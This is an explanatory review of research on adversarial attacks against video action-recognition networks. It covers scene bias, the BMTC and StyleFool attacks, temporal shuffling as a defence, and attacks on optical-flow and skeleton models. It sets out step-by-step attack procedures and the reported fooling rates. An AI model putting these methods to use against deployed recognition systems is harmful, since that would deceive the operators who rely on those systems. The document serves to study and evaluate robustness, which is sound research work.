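A misleading background is a harsher test than stripes, which only remove a cue. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used videos in which a person performing one Kinetics action appears on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Each model chose among five labels: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones.

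| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (SlowFast's slow pathway alone) | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

CLIP and SigLIP2 match single images with text, so they received only the middle frame. InternVL3 is a video-language model. Every model chose the action suggested by the background more often than the person's actual action. The larger InternVL3 recognised the person's action more often than the smaller one, but the background misled it just as often. With more frames, InternVL3 recognised the person's action more often and was misled by the background less often.

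With all 400 labels available, Slow-Only predicted the person's action for 11.7% of the videos and the background's action for 26.2%. For the other 62%, it predicted a label that matched neither. A mismatched background therefore often causes a wrong prediction without making the model predict the action associated with that background.

The effect varies widely between actions, including sports. With an ice rink as the background, CLIP classified 69.4% of the videos as "ice skating" and none as the person's real action. With backgrounds from ballet videos, it never labeled a video "dancing ballet". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias is strongest when a background is distinctive and nearly always accompanies the same action.

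*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) found a similar split using computer-generated people, whose movements stay exactly the same when the scene changes. It tested five models on each action in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Accuracy for golf depended strongly on the scene, while accuracy for jogging and cartwheels hardly did. The park also made the models more likely to predict a few labels, including golf, whatever the person was doing.

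Video-language models can even report an action when nobody is there. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed several of these models an empty snowy mountain, and the models described someone skiing or snowboarding. An action can also mislead the models about the scene. When people boxed in a library, the models described the place as a boxing ring.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *MoHallBench* (2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about the action in a video, where one of the wrong options is an action that the scene makes plausible. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) describes models that recognise the surroundings correctly but name an action the video doesn't contain, and proposes training that makes the surroundings a less useful guide to the action. Many earlier remedies replace or mask the background during training, according to *Disentangling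 Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025).

Removing the background from training videos is not a good solution. When Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on cut-out people alone, the network predicted the background's action for only 2.1% of the mixed videos, down from 23.4%. But its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. The background usually matches the action in ordinary videos, so using it helps a network classify them.

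### How a shared cue could break several sports at once

A small example with invented numbers shows how this reliance could produce a universal perturbation. Suppose a network computes three scores:

- soccer = 2s + m₁
- hockey = 2s + m₂
- playing guitar = 1.0

Here s is the strength of the grass-pitch cue, m₁ is the strength of soccer movements and m₂ that of hockey movements. In a soccer clip, s is 1, m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is 0. In a hockey clip, m₁ and m₂ change places. Now suppose a perturbation lowers s by 0.8 and leaves the movement cues alone:

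| Clip | Soccer | Hockey | Guitar | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Soccer |
| Soccer, perturbed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Guitar |
| Hockey | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Hockey |
| Hockey, perturbed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Guitar |

The same change makes the network misclassify both clips, although it can still tell the two movements apart. The soccer score minus the hockey score is m₁ − m₂, which doesn't contain s, so lowering s by any amount can't make the network mistake soccer for hockey.

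To cause that swap, an attacker would have to raise m₂ by more than 0.5. But the same change would make a hockey clip look even more like hockey. So a perturbation that changes the shared cue helps the attacker with both sports, while one that changes movement helps with one sport and makes the attack on the other harder.

If universal perturbations weaken a scene cue, the wrong labels should mostly fall outside the group of sports that share the scene. For example, a model should mislabel soccer clips as playing guitar or cooking more often than as hockey.

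Testing this requires a baseline, because most wrong labels lie outside any small group. If ten of the 101 classes in UCF101 took place on grass, a randomly chosen wrong label for a soccer clip would fall outside the group 91% of the time. It is better to compare the new label with the network's second choice before the attack, which often comes from a similar sport. In the earlier basketball example, the runners-up were all ball sports. The attack on all frames changed the label to a discus throw, which fits the prediction, while the attack on one frame changed it to the original second choice, a tennis swing, which doesn't. But the attacker computed both perturbations for that one clip, so neither result properly tests the prediction.

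Researchers would also have to define the groups before looking at the results. One of the universal perturbations described earlier changed the prediction for biking to "golf swing". That counts as leaving the group if roads and golf courses are separate scenes, but not if both are classed as "outdoors".

Diving48 offers a cleaner test, which nobody seems to have tried. All 48 scores would contain the same 2s, so lowering s would not change their order, and a perturbation that affected only the pool cue would never change the label. If universal perturbations worked as well on a network trained only on dives as on one trained on all of UCF101, they would have to exploit something other than the scene.

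The example also simplifies how networks work. Real networks don't add up separate scene and movement cues, and a perturbation that weakens a network's response to grass may well disturb its response to a kick. The example also explains only attacks on actions that share a scene. A guitar clip doesn't show a sports pitch, so it keeps the right label when s is lowered, but the universal perturbations in the literature worked on most of UCF101, including guitar clips.

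### BMTC: mixing in another action's background

An attacker could strengthen a misleading scene cue instead of weakening the right one. Suppose the guitar score is 1.0 + 2r, where r is the strength of a concert-stage cue and is 0 in both sports clips. Raising r by 0.8 lifts the guitar score to 2.6, just above the correct sport's 2.5, so the same change again makes the model misclassify both clips.

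Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, built an attack on this idea. They argue that actions and backgrounds are so closely linked, surfing with the sea for example, that mixing in the wrong background might mislead a network. The attack, called BMTC, is meant to transfer from a surrogate to other networks:

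1. Take one random video from each class, choose a frame, and remove the people and the objects they are using. This gives one background per class.
2. Train the surrogate a little further, so that it recognises these backgrounds as well as the actions.
3. For each frame of the clip under attack, choose a background by reinforcement learning, using the rewards described below.
4. Mix the two: new frame = 0.8 × original frame + 0.2 × background.
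5. Starting from the mixed clip, run ten steps of PGD on the surrogate. The steps push the label towards the action that the background came from, and also favour similar gradients in neighbouring frames.

The choice in step 3 depends on three rewards. The attack reward is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the right one, so it rises as the surrogate gets closer to a mistake. The transfer reward is the same quantity averaged over three target networks, with a weight of 0.3. The third reward, with a weight of 0.1, is higher when neighbouring frames have similar backgrounds, so that the added picture doesn't change abruptly.

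The gradient term in step 5 is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of consecutive frames. Some earlier attacks made neighbouring frames as different as possible. Li, Ni and Pang believe this pushes the perturbation in conflicting directions, so they include the term.

#### Whether the mixing stays within the budget

Mixing in the background at a weight of 0.2 can easily exceed the perturbation budget of 16/255. If a pixel value is 40 in the clip and 200 in the background, the mixed value is 72, a change of 32. But the mixed clip is only the starting point. In the published formula, PGD pulls each value back to within 16 of the original clip after every step, so this one ends up no higher than 56, and the finished perturbation is within the budget.

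The background still largely determines the direction of the change wherever it is much brighter or darker than the clip. Each step moves a value by 1.6, so ten steps can bring a value that starts at the upper limit back to roughly its original level, but not down to the lower limit.

#### How well it transfers

Li, Ni and Pang used the same three kinds of network as the temporal translation study: NL, SlowFast and TPN. These are the average fooling rates over the 12 pairs in which the surrogate and the target are of different kinds:

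| Attack, budget 16/255 | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Temporal translation | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| BMTC | 66.3% | 75.7% |

BMTC beat temporal translation in all 12 pairs on both datasets. Temporal translation did better in only one transfer result, between two versions of TPN on Kinetics, where it reached 89.3% and BMTC 84.3%. BMTC also did better on newer architectures, though at lower rates. It fooled InternVideo2.5, which combines a video encoder with a language model, on 33% to 37% of Kinetics clips, while temporal translation did so on 24% to 29%.

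The comparison favours BMTC in one respect, because its transfer reward uses the outputs of the target networks, which a pure transfer attack doesn't have. When Li, Ni and Pang set this reward's weight to zero, the average on UCF101 dropped to 58.1%. That is still nine points above temporal translation, but only about half of BMTC's original lead.

The success of the attack also depends heavily on the budget:

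| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fooling rate, UCF101 | 5.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% | 94.0% |

At 8/255, a common perturbation limit for white-box attacks, BMTC failed on more than two thirds of the clips. All the UCF101 rates come from 101 videos, one per class, so each rate could be off by several points. The videos cover every sport in the dataset, but the study reports no results by class.

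### Does BMTC work because of the scene?

BMTC mixes in backgrounds and transfers well, so it is tempting to conclude that networks fail because they rely on the scene. The study's own results allow a closer look. Li, Ni and Pang removed parts of the attack in turn, and averaging over the same 12 pairs on UCF101 gives:

| Version of the attack | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| PGD alone | 13.5% |
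| PGD pushing towards the background's action | 28.5% |
| The same, with similar gradients in neighbouring frames | 45.6% |
| PGD with background mixing only | 49.8% |
| BMTC without the gradient term | 55.5% |
| BMTC | 66.3% |

Mixing a background into the clip adds about 21 points to the version that has everything else, but the attack reached 45.6% without it. Keeping the gradients similar accounts for 17 of those 45.6 points and has no obvious connection with scenes. It may simply make the perturbation steadier and less closely fitted to the surrogate, as averaging does in temporal translation.

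A run with a single PGD step comes closest to isolating the effect of the background. If the step size stayed at 1.6, the perturbation in that run was almost entirely the background picture of another place, made faint enough to fit the budget. It fooled the target models on 31.4% of clips, more than twice the rate of ten ordinary PGD steps.

The damage may come from the background photograph's broad patches of light and dark rather than from the place it shows. In the U3D experiments, even smooth noise with random settings, which contains no scene, fooled C3D on many videos at half this budget.

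Varying the strength of the mix doesn't settle the question either. The average fooling rate rose from 54.0% at a strength of 0.1 to 66.3% at 0.2, then fell to 40.0% at 0.4. The fall might suggest that the foreign scene isn't the cause, since a stronger mix of it might be expected to work better. But the scene may no longer be recognisable at 0.4, because any pixel value that differs from the background by more than 40 reaches the limit of 16, which reduces much of the picture to "brighter" or "darker".

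Li, Ni and Pang also tried the mixing on ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph. Adding backgrounds to the momentum attack raised its transfer rates by 6 to 11 points, so the benefit is not specific to actions. Scenes could still be responsible, since photographs of fish usually show water, but because the effect also appears in photographs, it is weak evidence about sports in particular.

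The ImageNet tests also include a rough control, an older attack called AdMix that mixes in whole images from other categories, objects included. Without backgrounds, AdMix transferred better than the momentum attack with backgrounds in all 12 pairs of different networks, by 14 to 22 points. Adding backgrounds to AdMix changed its results by less than three points in either direction. These results don't suggest that backgrounds work better than other images, though the two attacks may differ in more than the images they mix in.

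A proper control for video would keep the selection, the mixing strength and the PGD steps the same and change only the picture. Researchers could use the people without the background, a background from the clip's own class, or a scrambled background with the same colours and textures but no recognisable place. If the real backgrounds from other classes worked clearly better than all of these, the scene would be the likely cause.

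Looking at the wrong labels the network gives would also help test whether the scene matters. If it does, the network should often label a soccer clip mixed with a concert stage as a musical action. Fooling rates don't include these labels, and even the labels would be ambiguous for the full attack, because step 5 pushes the clip towards the musical label anyway. Another good test would be to attack a network trained with StillMix, which blends still frames into videos in almost the same way as BMTC, but to teach the network to ignore them.

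A clear result could show that a foreign scene misleads many networks, but not that one perturbation misleads a network on many sports, because BMTC computes a new perturbation for every clip.

### StyleFool: changing colour and texture

A pitch is recognisable partly by its colour and texture, and an attacker can change these without adding anything to the picture. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, did this with style transfer, the technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. For an untargeted attack, the procedure is:

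1. Reduce the clip's first frame to three main colours, and search other videos for a frame whose main colours are as close as possible.
2. Redraw the whole clip in the style of that frame.
3. If the network still gives the right label, query it repeatedly and adjust the pixels until the label changes.

Step 2 balances four terms. The content term keeps the features of each redrawn frame close to those of the original, so that players stay recognisable. The style term matches a Gram matrix, a table that records which features tend to occur together in a picture but not where, so it copies colours and textures without the layout. The third term keeps each frame smooth, and the fourth prevents flicker by keeping each frame consistent with the next.

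Cao and colleagues set no budget ε on the redrawing and rely on the similar colours in step 1 to make the result look natural. Only the later adjustments have a limit, which is 5% of the colour scale (about 13/255), measured from the redrawn clip.

On 100 videos each from UCF101 and HMDB51, StyleFool succeeded every time against both C3D and I3D. Untargeted attacks took 1,500 to 6,600 queries on average, and targeted ones 24,000 to 65,000. In the untargeted attacks, the networks mislabelled half of the redrawn clips without any further adjustment, even though the clips kept their shapes and movements and their new colours were as close to the old ones as the search could find. C3D mislabels 15% of UCF101 and 33% of HMDB51 without any attack, so some of these clips may have been mislabelled before they were redrawn, unless Cao and colleagues excluded those.

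For a targeted attack, StyleFool takes the style from a frame of the target class. The attacker repeats each candidate frame to fill a clip and favours frames whose clips the network confidently assigns to the target. If the target is "diving", this probably favours frames that show a lot of the pool. The Gram matrix can transfer the blue and the ripples of the water, though not the outline of a diving board. In that case, StyleFool would be adding part of a scene cue, much as BMTC does.

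But the new style covers the players as well as the pitch, so the results don't show whether the fooled network relied on the texture of the grass, the colour of the shirts or both. Cao and colleagues decided against restyling only part of the frame because a region's style is likely to change as the actor moves. Masks that follow the player through the video, like those used to create SCUBA, could solve that problem and let researchers restyle the pitch alone.

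## Motion and frame order

Every frame of a clip shows the setting, such as a pitch or a pool, but movement exists only in the changes between frames. Researchers can therefore remove the movement and keep the setting by shuffling the frames. If a network recognises a sport mainly from its surroundings, shuffling should reduce its accuracy only slightly.

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. Three of the five researchers had also worked on *Just One Moment*, the study of one-frame attacks. The team found that shuffling weakened perturbations much more than it harmed predictions, and tried to use this difference as a defence.

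### How much a prediction depends on movement

The researchers picked ten test videos from each of the 400 classes in Kinetics-400 and kept the 1,900 that four networks (I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D) all labelled correctly. X3D, a smaller network related to SlowFast's fast pathway, takes 16 frames, and the others take 32.

One test removed all movement by filling the clip with copies of a single frame, and was repeated for each frame in turn. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 62.3% (ir-CSN) and 69.4% (SlowFast), still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing.

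They also divided each clip into chunks and shuffled the frames within each chunk. Larger chunks lowered accuracy more, but every network was still more accurate on fully shuffled clips than on one repeated frame. Shuffling rows of pixels in the same way, which scrambles the picture but keeps the frames in order, lowered accuracy far more.

The effect varied between videos. Over 100 random frame orders, the networks always recognised a video of someone with a horse on a breeding farm. They did moderately well on a video of someone getting a tattoo, where the tattoo machine is the main clue. They often mislabelled a video of a person eating chips in front of a wooden wall, because neither the wall nor the hand is a strong clue to the action.

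The choice of videos makes the networks look less dependent on movement than they probably are. More than half of the original 4,000 videos were excluded because at least one network got them wrong, and those may include many like the one with the chips. But the selection can't explain the whole result. I3D labelled 69.1% of the remaining 1,900 videos correctly from one repeated frame, or about 1,313. Even if it had failed on every excluded video, it would still have labelled about a third of all 4,000 correctly.

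The result also depends on the dataset. It would probably be weaker on Something-Something V2, where a transformer that never compares frames scored less than half as high as it did on Kinetics.

### A toy experiment with three cues

To control the cues directly, Hwang and colleagues generated short videos of an object moving across a background. They used eight classes, with eight options each for the background, object and direction of movement. In one dataset, the background, object and direction all identified the class. In another, the object and direction did, while the background was random. In the last, only the direction did. Each dataset had 1,600 eight-frame videos, and the researchers trained a small 3D convolutional network on three quarters of them.

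When the background or object identified the class, the network still classified videos well after their frames were shuffled. When only the direction of motion identified the class, accuracy after a complete shuffle was low, at 28.7%, but still more than twice the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Hwang and colleagues' explanation is that a shuffled clip still contains short stretches of frames in the right order. For example, if the frames are shuffled to 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, a filter that covers three frames at a time, or two at the ends of the clip, receives the groups (2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 5). Three of these five groups are in order. On the Kinetics videos, accuracy after shuffling was higher when more of the groups were in order.

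An object moving right passes through the same positions as one moving left, so shuffling all the frames makes the two videos indistinguishable unless the starting point reveals the direction. A perfect network could still identify the line of movement, but it would choose the correct direction only half the time. The 28.7% accuracy is therefore between random guessing and a maximum of about 50%.

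### Why the perturbation depends on frame order

The researchers then attacked the 1,900 videos with 30 steps of I-FGSM at a budget of 4/255 and shuffled the frames afterwards, so that each frame kept its own part of the perturbation. I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN recovered to more than 50% accuracy at every chunk size, while X3D recovered less. For I3D and SlowFast, the attack followed by shuffling lowered accuracy barely more than shuffling alone.

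To find out why, they compared several kinds of perturbation. The figures are the accuracy that remained:

| Test | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated, no attack | 69.1% | 69.4% | 62.3% | 67.4% |
| I-FGSM on the whole clip | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Perturbation computed for each frame separately | 1.0% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| Same perturbation on every frame | 17.9% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 8.3% |
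| I-FGSM, then one attacked frame repeated | 61.1% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 45.9% |

The attack is stronger when the perturbation changes over time, but a constant perturbation still fooled the networks on 72% to 92% of the videos. In the last row, each copy of the repeated frame still carries the perturbation made for that picture, but most of the effect is gone because nearly every copy is at the wrong position in the clip.

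A network needs little information about frame order to recognise an action, but the attack on it needs a lot. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that one pixel, followed over four frames, contributes to the score of the correct class with weights of +2, −1, +2 and −1.

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying a pixel's values in four frames by 2, −1, 2 and −1, then adding the results. If the pixel shows a still background with value 1, it contributes 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, whatever the order of the frames. An attacker who can change each value by at most 1 can lower the score by up to 6 by adding −1, +1, −1, +1. Shifted by one frame, to +1, −1, +1, −1, the same perturbation raises the score by 6, and its average effect over all possible orders is zero. Subtracting 1 from every frame lowers the score by only 2, but it does so in any frame order.

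| Change to the pixel over four frames | Effect in the right order | Average effect after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1 | −6 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 |

Shuffling preserves the scene because it is the same in every frame, but disrupts the perturbation because the attacker fitted it to the weight at each position. Real networks are much more complex, but their behaviour fits this account. When Hwang and colleagues attacked a clip made of one repeated frame, the perturbation differed greatly between positions. Shuffling worked best in I3D and SlowFast, where a perturbation loses most of its effect when moved to a neighbouring frame. It helped less in ir-CSN and X3D, where perturbations work about as well on nearby frames.

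A perturbation that only weakened the network's response to scene cues such as grass in every frame should work in any order. Shuffling nearly cancels the I-FGSM attack on I3D and SlowFast, so that attack must mostly exploit how these networks combine frames. Constant perturbations are more likely to attack scene cues, and on UCF101 a universal pattern repeated in every frame worked about as well as one that changed from frame to frame.

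The selection of videos also matters here. If four networks all recognise a clip, they may do so with high confidence, and would then easily return to the correct label once the perturbation becomes less effective.

### Shuffling as a defence

A defender doesn't know which clips contain a perturbation and has to shuffle them all. To limit the damage to ordinary clips, Hwang and colleagues move short runs of frames over short distances:

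1. Start at the first position in the new clip.
2. Pick a random frame from the original that is no more than h₁ positions away, but not the frame at the same position.
3. Copy h₂ consecutive frames, starting with the one picked.
4. Move on by h₂ positions and repeat until the new clip is full.

If h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 3, position 10 receives a frame drawn from frames 6 to 14. If the draw is 14, frames 14 to 16 fill positions 10 to 12. Each draw is independent, so some frames appear twice and others not at all. The defender makes ten such versions of the clip and combines the network's predictions.

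The best settings differ between networks. For SlowFast, h₁ is 2, because a shift of four frames could move a perturbation from one weak frame to the next. For ir-CSN and X3D it is 16, because a perturbation has to move further before it loses its effect. These are the reported accuracies with the defence in place:

| Network | No attack | I-FGSM | Flickering | One frame | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
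| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52.2% |

For I3D under I-FGSM, this is a rise from 0.3% to 94.1%, but a 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues found that shuffling gave almost no protection. The original study also gives reason for caution, because the researchers chose each network's settings based on results from the same 1,900 videos.

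The last column gives another. EOT, or expectation over transformation, is an adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the defence. It averages the gradient over many random versions of the defence so that the perturbation works on most of them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. But all four networks did better against EOT than against I-FGSM, which ignores the defence. The version of EOT in these tests was evidently not strong, because an attacker who knows about the shuffling could always run I-FGSM, so a properly tuned adaptive attack should never do worse.

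A perturbation that is the same in every frame would be a better choice, since reordering the frames doesn't change it, but the comparison doesn't include one. FeatureFool comes close by copying an outline map from another video onto every frame. When Tang and colleagues applied temporal shuffling and a second video defence to 100 of their attacked videos, more than 60% still fooled the networks.

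Hwang and colleagues list Sports1M, the sports-only dataset, among those on which their findings still need testing. In a dataset where many sports share the same grass or pool, still frames might be less useful for predicting the label, so shuffling the frames might reduce accuracy on unattacked videos more.

### Attacking optical flow

A network that receives only optical flow should depend far more on movement. In the classic two-stream design, flow alone was more accurate than colour frames on UCF101 (83.7% against 73.0%). Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) attacked a flow-only network in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*.

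Their difficulty was that an attacker changes pixels, while the network receives flow. The usual algorithms for estimating flow, such as TV-L1 and Farneback, don't provide a convenient gradient. The researchers therefore used FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow, and ran backpropagation through both networks. Write iₙ for frame n, Xₙ for the flow from that frame to the next, and C for the loss. The gradient for a frame in the middle of the clip is then

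∂C/∂iₙ = (∂C/∂Xₙ₋₁)(∂Xₙ₋₁/∂iₙ) + (∂C/∂Xₙ)(∂Xₙ/∂iₙ)

There are two terms because each frame affects both the flow from the previous frame and the flow to the next one. Changing one frame therefore creates false movement twice, when the perturbation appears and when it disappears.

The target model took 11 frames, from which FlowNet2 computed ten flow fields, and labelled 74.0% of these short clips correctly. The strongest attack perturbed the frame with the largest average gradient. If the label hadn't changed, it recomputed all the gradients and went on to the next frame. With ε at 0.005, which seems to mean 0.5% of the colour scale, or slightly more than 1/255, the attack cut accuracy to 3.8%. Successful attacks changed about three of the 11 frames on average. Across all the values of ε tested, more than 40% of successful attacks needed to change only one frame.

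The perturbations carried over less well to networks that used other flow algorithms. These are the accuracies after a single FGSM step on all frames:

| Flow algorithm of the target | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2, used for the attack | 74.0% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| TV-L1 | 69.6% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 29.8% |
| Farneback | 68.9% | 68.3% | 40.6% | 28.0% |

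At the smallest perturbation budget, most of the effect was specific to FlowNet2 and its classifier. At the largest budget, about 9/255, the targets lost more than half of their accuracy. Large enough pixel changes evidently produce some false movement in any flow algorithm's output.

In one example, the network recognised a rowing clip with 99.8% confidence, but after the attacks it labelled the clip as breaststroke or front crawl. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that water leaves a distinct signature in the flow, which is plausible because ripples move. Flow removes the pool's colour but may still capture the water's movement. Even a network that receives only movement may therefore rely partly on the scene, though one example can't show how common this is.

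### Using motion to save queries

An attacker without the target's gradients can use movement in another way, to decide which changes are worth trying. In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) began, like many query-based attacks, with random noise and used the target's outputs to estimate which noise brings it closer to a mistake. They then rearranged the noise according to a motion map, which gives the horizontal and vertical movement (u, v) at each point of the picture:

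new noise at (x, y) = original noise at (u, v)

If the motion map holds the values (4, 5) at a point, that point takes the noise value stored at position (4, 5). All points with the same movement therefore receive the same noise, which forms blocks that follow the moving parts of the scene. In each round, the attacker queries the target with these blocks added and subtracted, updates the gradient estimate, takes a PGD step and checks the label. This takes three queries per round.

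With a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of videos from four datasets. On UCF101, it needed an average of 4,748 queries against I3D, compared with 8,819 for V-BAD, the earlier method that starts from image models. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the motion map to see what it contributed. The average numbers of queries were:

| Noise | I3D, Kinetics | TSN2D, Kinetics | I3D, UCF101 | TSN2D, UCF101 |
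|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random noise in each frame | 11,416 | 15,966 | 15,798 | 30,337 |
| Same random noise in every frame | 8,258 | 8,392 | 22,908 | 16,620 |
| Random map, nonzero only where something moves | 10,250 | 9,166 | 13,773 | 17,718 |
| Real motion map | 3,089 | 2,494 | 6,876 | 8,399 |

The map had to show which points move together. A map that only marked the moving areas, filling them with random values, gave little or no benefit.

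TSN2D applies an image classifier to separate frames and averages the results, so it can hardly use movement. Yet the real map saved at least as large a share of the queries on TSN2D as on I3D, which suggests that the savings don't come from the networks' dependence on movement. Points that move together usually belong to the same person or object, and noise that follows an object may be useful against any network that recognises objects. Blocks also give the attacker fewer values to search.

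The attack worked less well on videos with unclear motion maps. The failures that Zhang and colleagues show include a basketball dunk and a breaststroke clip, in which the athlete is small and little changes between frames. In another failure, I3D had assigned "golf driving" a probability of 0.9999, so the network's confidence may have been the cause.

The perturbations also affected a network that receives only optical flow, although the attack had targeted a colour network. On Something-Something V2, the flow network's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 12.4% when it used flow extracted from the attacked videos. The experiment did not compare this drop with the effect of random noise of the same size, which may also disturb the flow.

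### Recognition without any scenery

Skeleton-based recognition uses only the positions of the body's joints in each frame, usually about 25 joints with three coordinates each, so the input contains no pool, court or racket. Most networks of this kind treat the body as a graph, with joints as points and bones as the lines between them. If networks were vulnerable only because they rely on scenery, skeleton-based ones should be hard to fool.

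*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) describes CIASA, the first attack on a graph network that recognizes actions from skeletons. It moves the joints while keeping the skeleton's proportions and movement plausible, and the effect persisted in computer-generated videos made from the altered skeletons. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) takes a similar approach, with the body's physical limits written as equations that the perturbation has to satisfy.

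Changes to a skeleton are hard to hide. A viewer may miss small errors in thousands of pixels, but a jittering joint looks wrong at once. SMART, the attack introduced in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), therefore penalises changes in bone length and acceleration as well as position. It reached high success rates on all the networks and datasets tested. Some of the mistakes were between quite different actions, such as standing up and putting on a shoe. Even when the researchers picked the wrong label at random, SMART produced it more than 70% of the time on average.

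Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that such attacks still leave visible noise, which is easier to notice in higher-quality recordings. They use a diffusion model (a type of generative model) trained on natural human motion to keep the altered movement realistic. In their user study, viewers noticed these changes less than those made by earlier attacks.

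An attack on bone lengths is even more restricted. In *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) multiply the length of each bone by a factor β that stays the same throughout the motion. Starting from the base of the spine, they place each joint j relative to the joint i before it:

new position of j = new position of i + β × (old position of j − old position of i)

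The attacker changes only about 30 bone lengths and adds no movement, although a longer arm sweeps a wider arc. On HDM05, a collection of 2,337 recorded motions, changes of at most 10% caused a network called ST-GCN to misclassify motions more than 70% of the time, and changes of at most 20% did so more than 90% of the time. In one case, the network classified a sideways punch as a clap. On the NTU dataset, which has 56,880 motions, the same 20% limit gave a success rate of just over 20%. The HDM05 network had far fewer examples to learn from, which may be why the attack succeeded more often against it.

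An action recognition network can therefore be easy to fool even when its input has no scenery and the perturbation doesn't change over time, though reliance on backgrounds may add to the problem in video. These skeleton attacks compute a new perturbation for each motion, so it's still unclear whether actions must share a scene for one perturbation to work on many of them. A single set of bone lengths that caused many actions to be misclassified would be strong evidence that they don't have to.

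### Transfer between skeleton networks

Attackers without access to a skeleton network's internals can also query it. Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Bones of Contention* that earlier query-based attacks needed very many queries, and they propose two that need fewer. In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume the attacker has no access to the target network, its training data or the labels. They train a model of natural motion and use it to compute the perturbation.

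The most detailed results on transfer come from *TASAR*, by Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024), who compared ten attacks on seven networks. On the NTU dataset with 60 actions, ordinary I-FGSM nearly always fooled the network used to compute the perturbation, but seldom any other:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, surrogate itself | I-FGSM, other networks | TASAR, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.3% | 13.2% | 38.8% |
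| MS-G3D | 100% | 22.0% | 41.1% |
| CTR-GCN | 95.2% | 24.7% | 46.4% |

Diao and colleagues trace the poor transfer to the surrogate's loss, which changes abruptly when the network's weights change slightly. A perturbation fitted to such a loss may depend on details that no other network shares. Their attack, TASAR, adds small extra layers to the surrogate, creates many slightly different versions of them, and averages the gradients. It also accounts for how each joint's position depends on its positions in earlier frames. Over all surrogates and two versions of the NTU dataset, TASAR fooled other networks 35.5% of the time, compared with about 12% for SMART. But with ST-GCN as the surrogate on the 120-action version, plain I-FGSM with momentum did slightly better.

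Basic attacks do not transfer much worse between skeleton networks than between video networks, although they should if shared scene cues were the main reason perturbations transfer between video networks. In the BMTC experiments, PGD fooled video networks of a different kind from the surrogate on about 15% of clips, close to the lowest I-FGSM rate in the table. A large gap appears only with specialised attacks, where BMTC did far better on video than TASAR did on skeletons. Scenery could explain some of that gap, but so could the larger number of values in a video, the sharper loss of skeleton networks or the different budgets, and no experiment has yet separated these effects.

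## How attacks and defences are evaluated

Temporal shuffling kept I3D at 94.1% accuracy under attack in tests by Hwang and colleagues, but Plinskiy and colleagues found that it gave almost no protection in VCR-Bench. These results could both be correct. A reported rate depends on which clips the researchers count, how strong the attack is and how much the attacker knows about the defence, and changing one of these can turn a good result into a bad one.

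### From counts to rates

Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 test clips correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 56 of those 80. The fooling rate is 56/80, or 70%. Robust accuracy, the share of all clips that the network still labels correctly under attack, is 24/100, or 24%. A weaker network that labels 50 clips correctly before the attack and mislabels 35 of them under attack also has a fooling rate of 70%, but its robust accuracy is only 15%. The fooling rate is more useful for comparing attacks, and robust accuracy for choosing a network.

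If researchers test only clips that the network labelled correctly before the attack, the two rates add up to 100%. Many transfer studies keep only clips that every network in the experiment labelled correctly. This makes the comparison between networks fairer but leaves out the difficult clips. Those are probably the easiest to attack, so the fooling rate may be lower than on ordinary footage.

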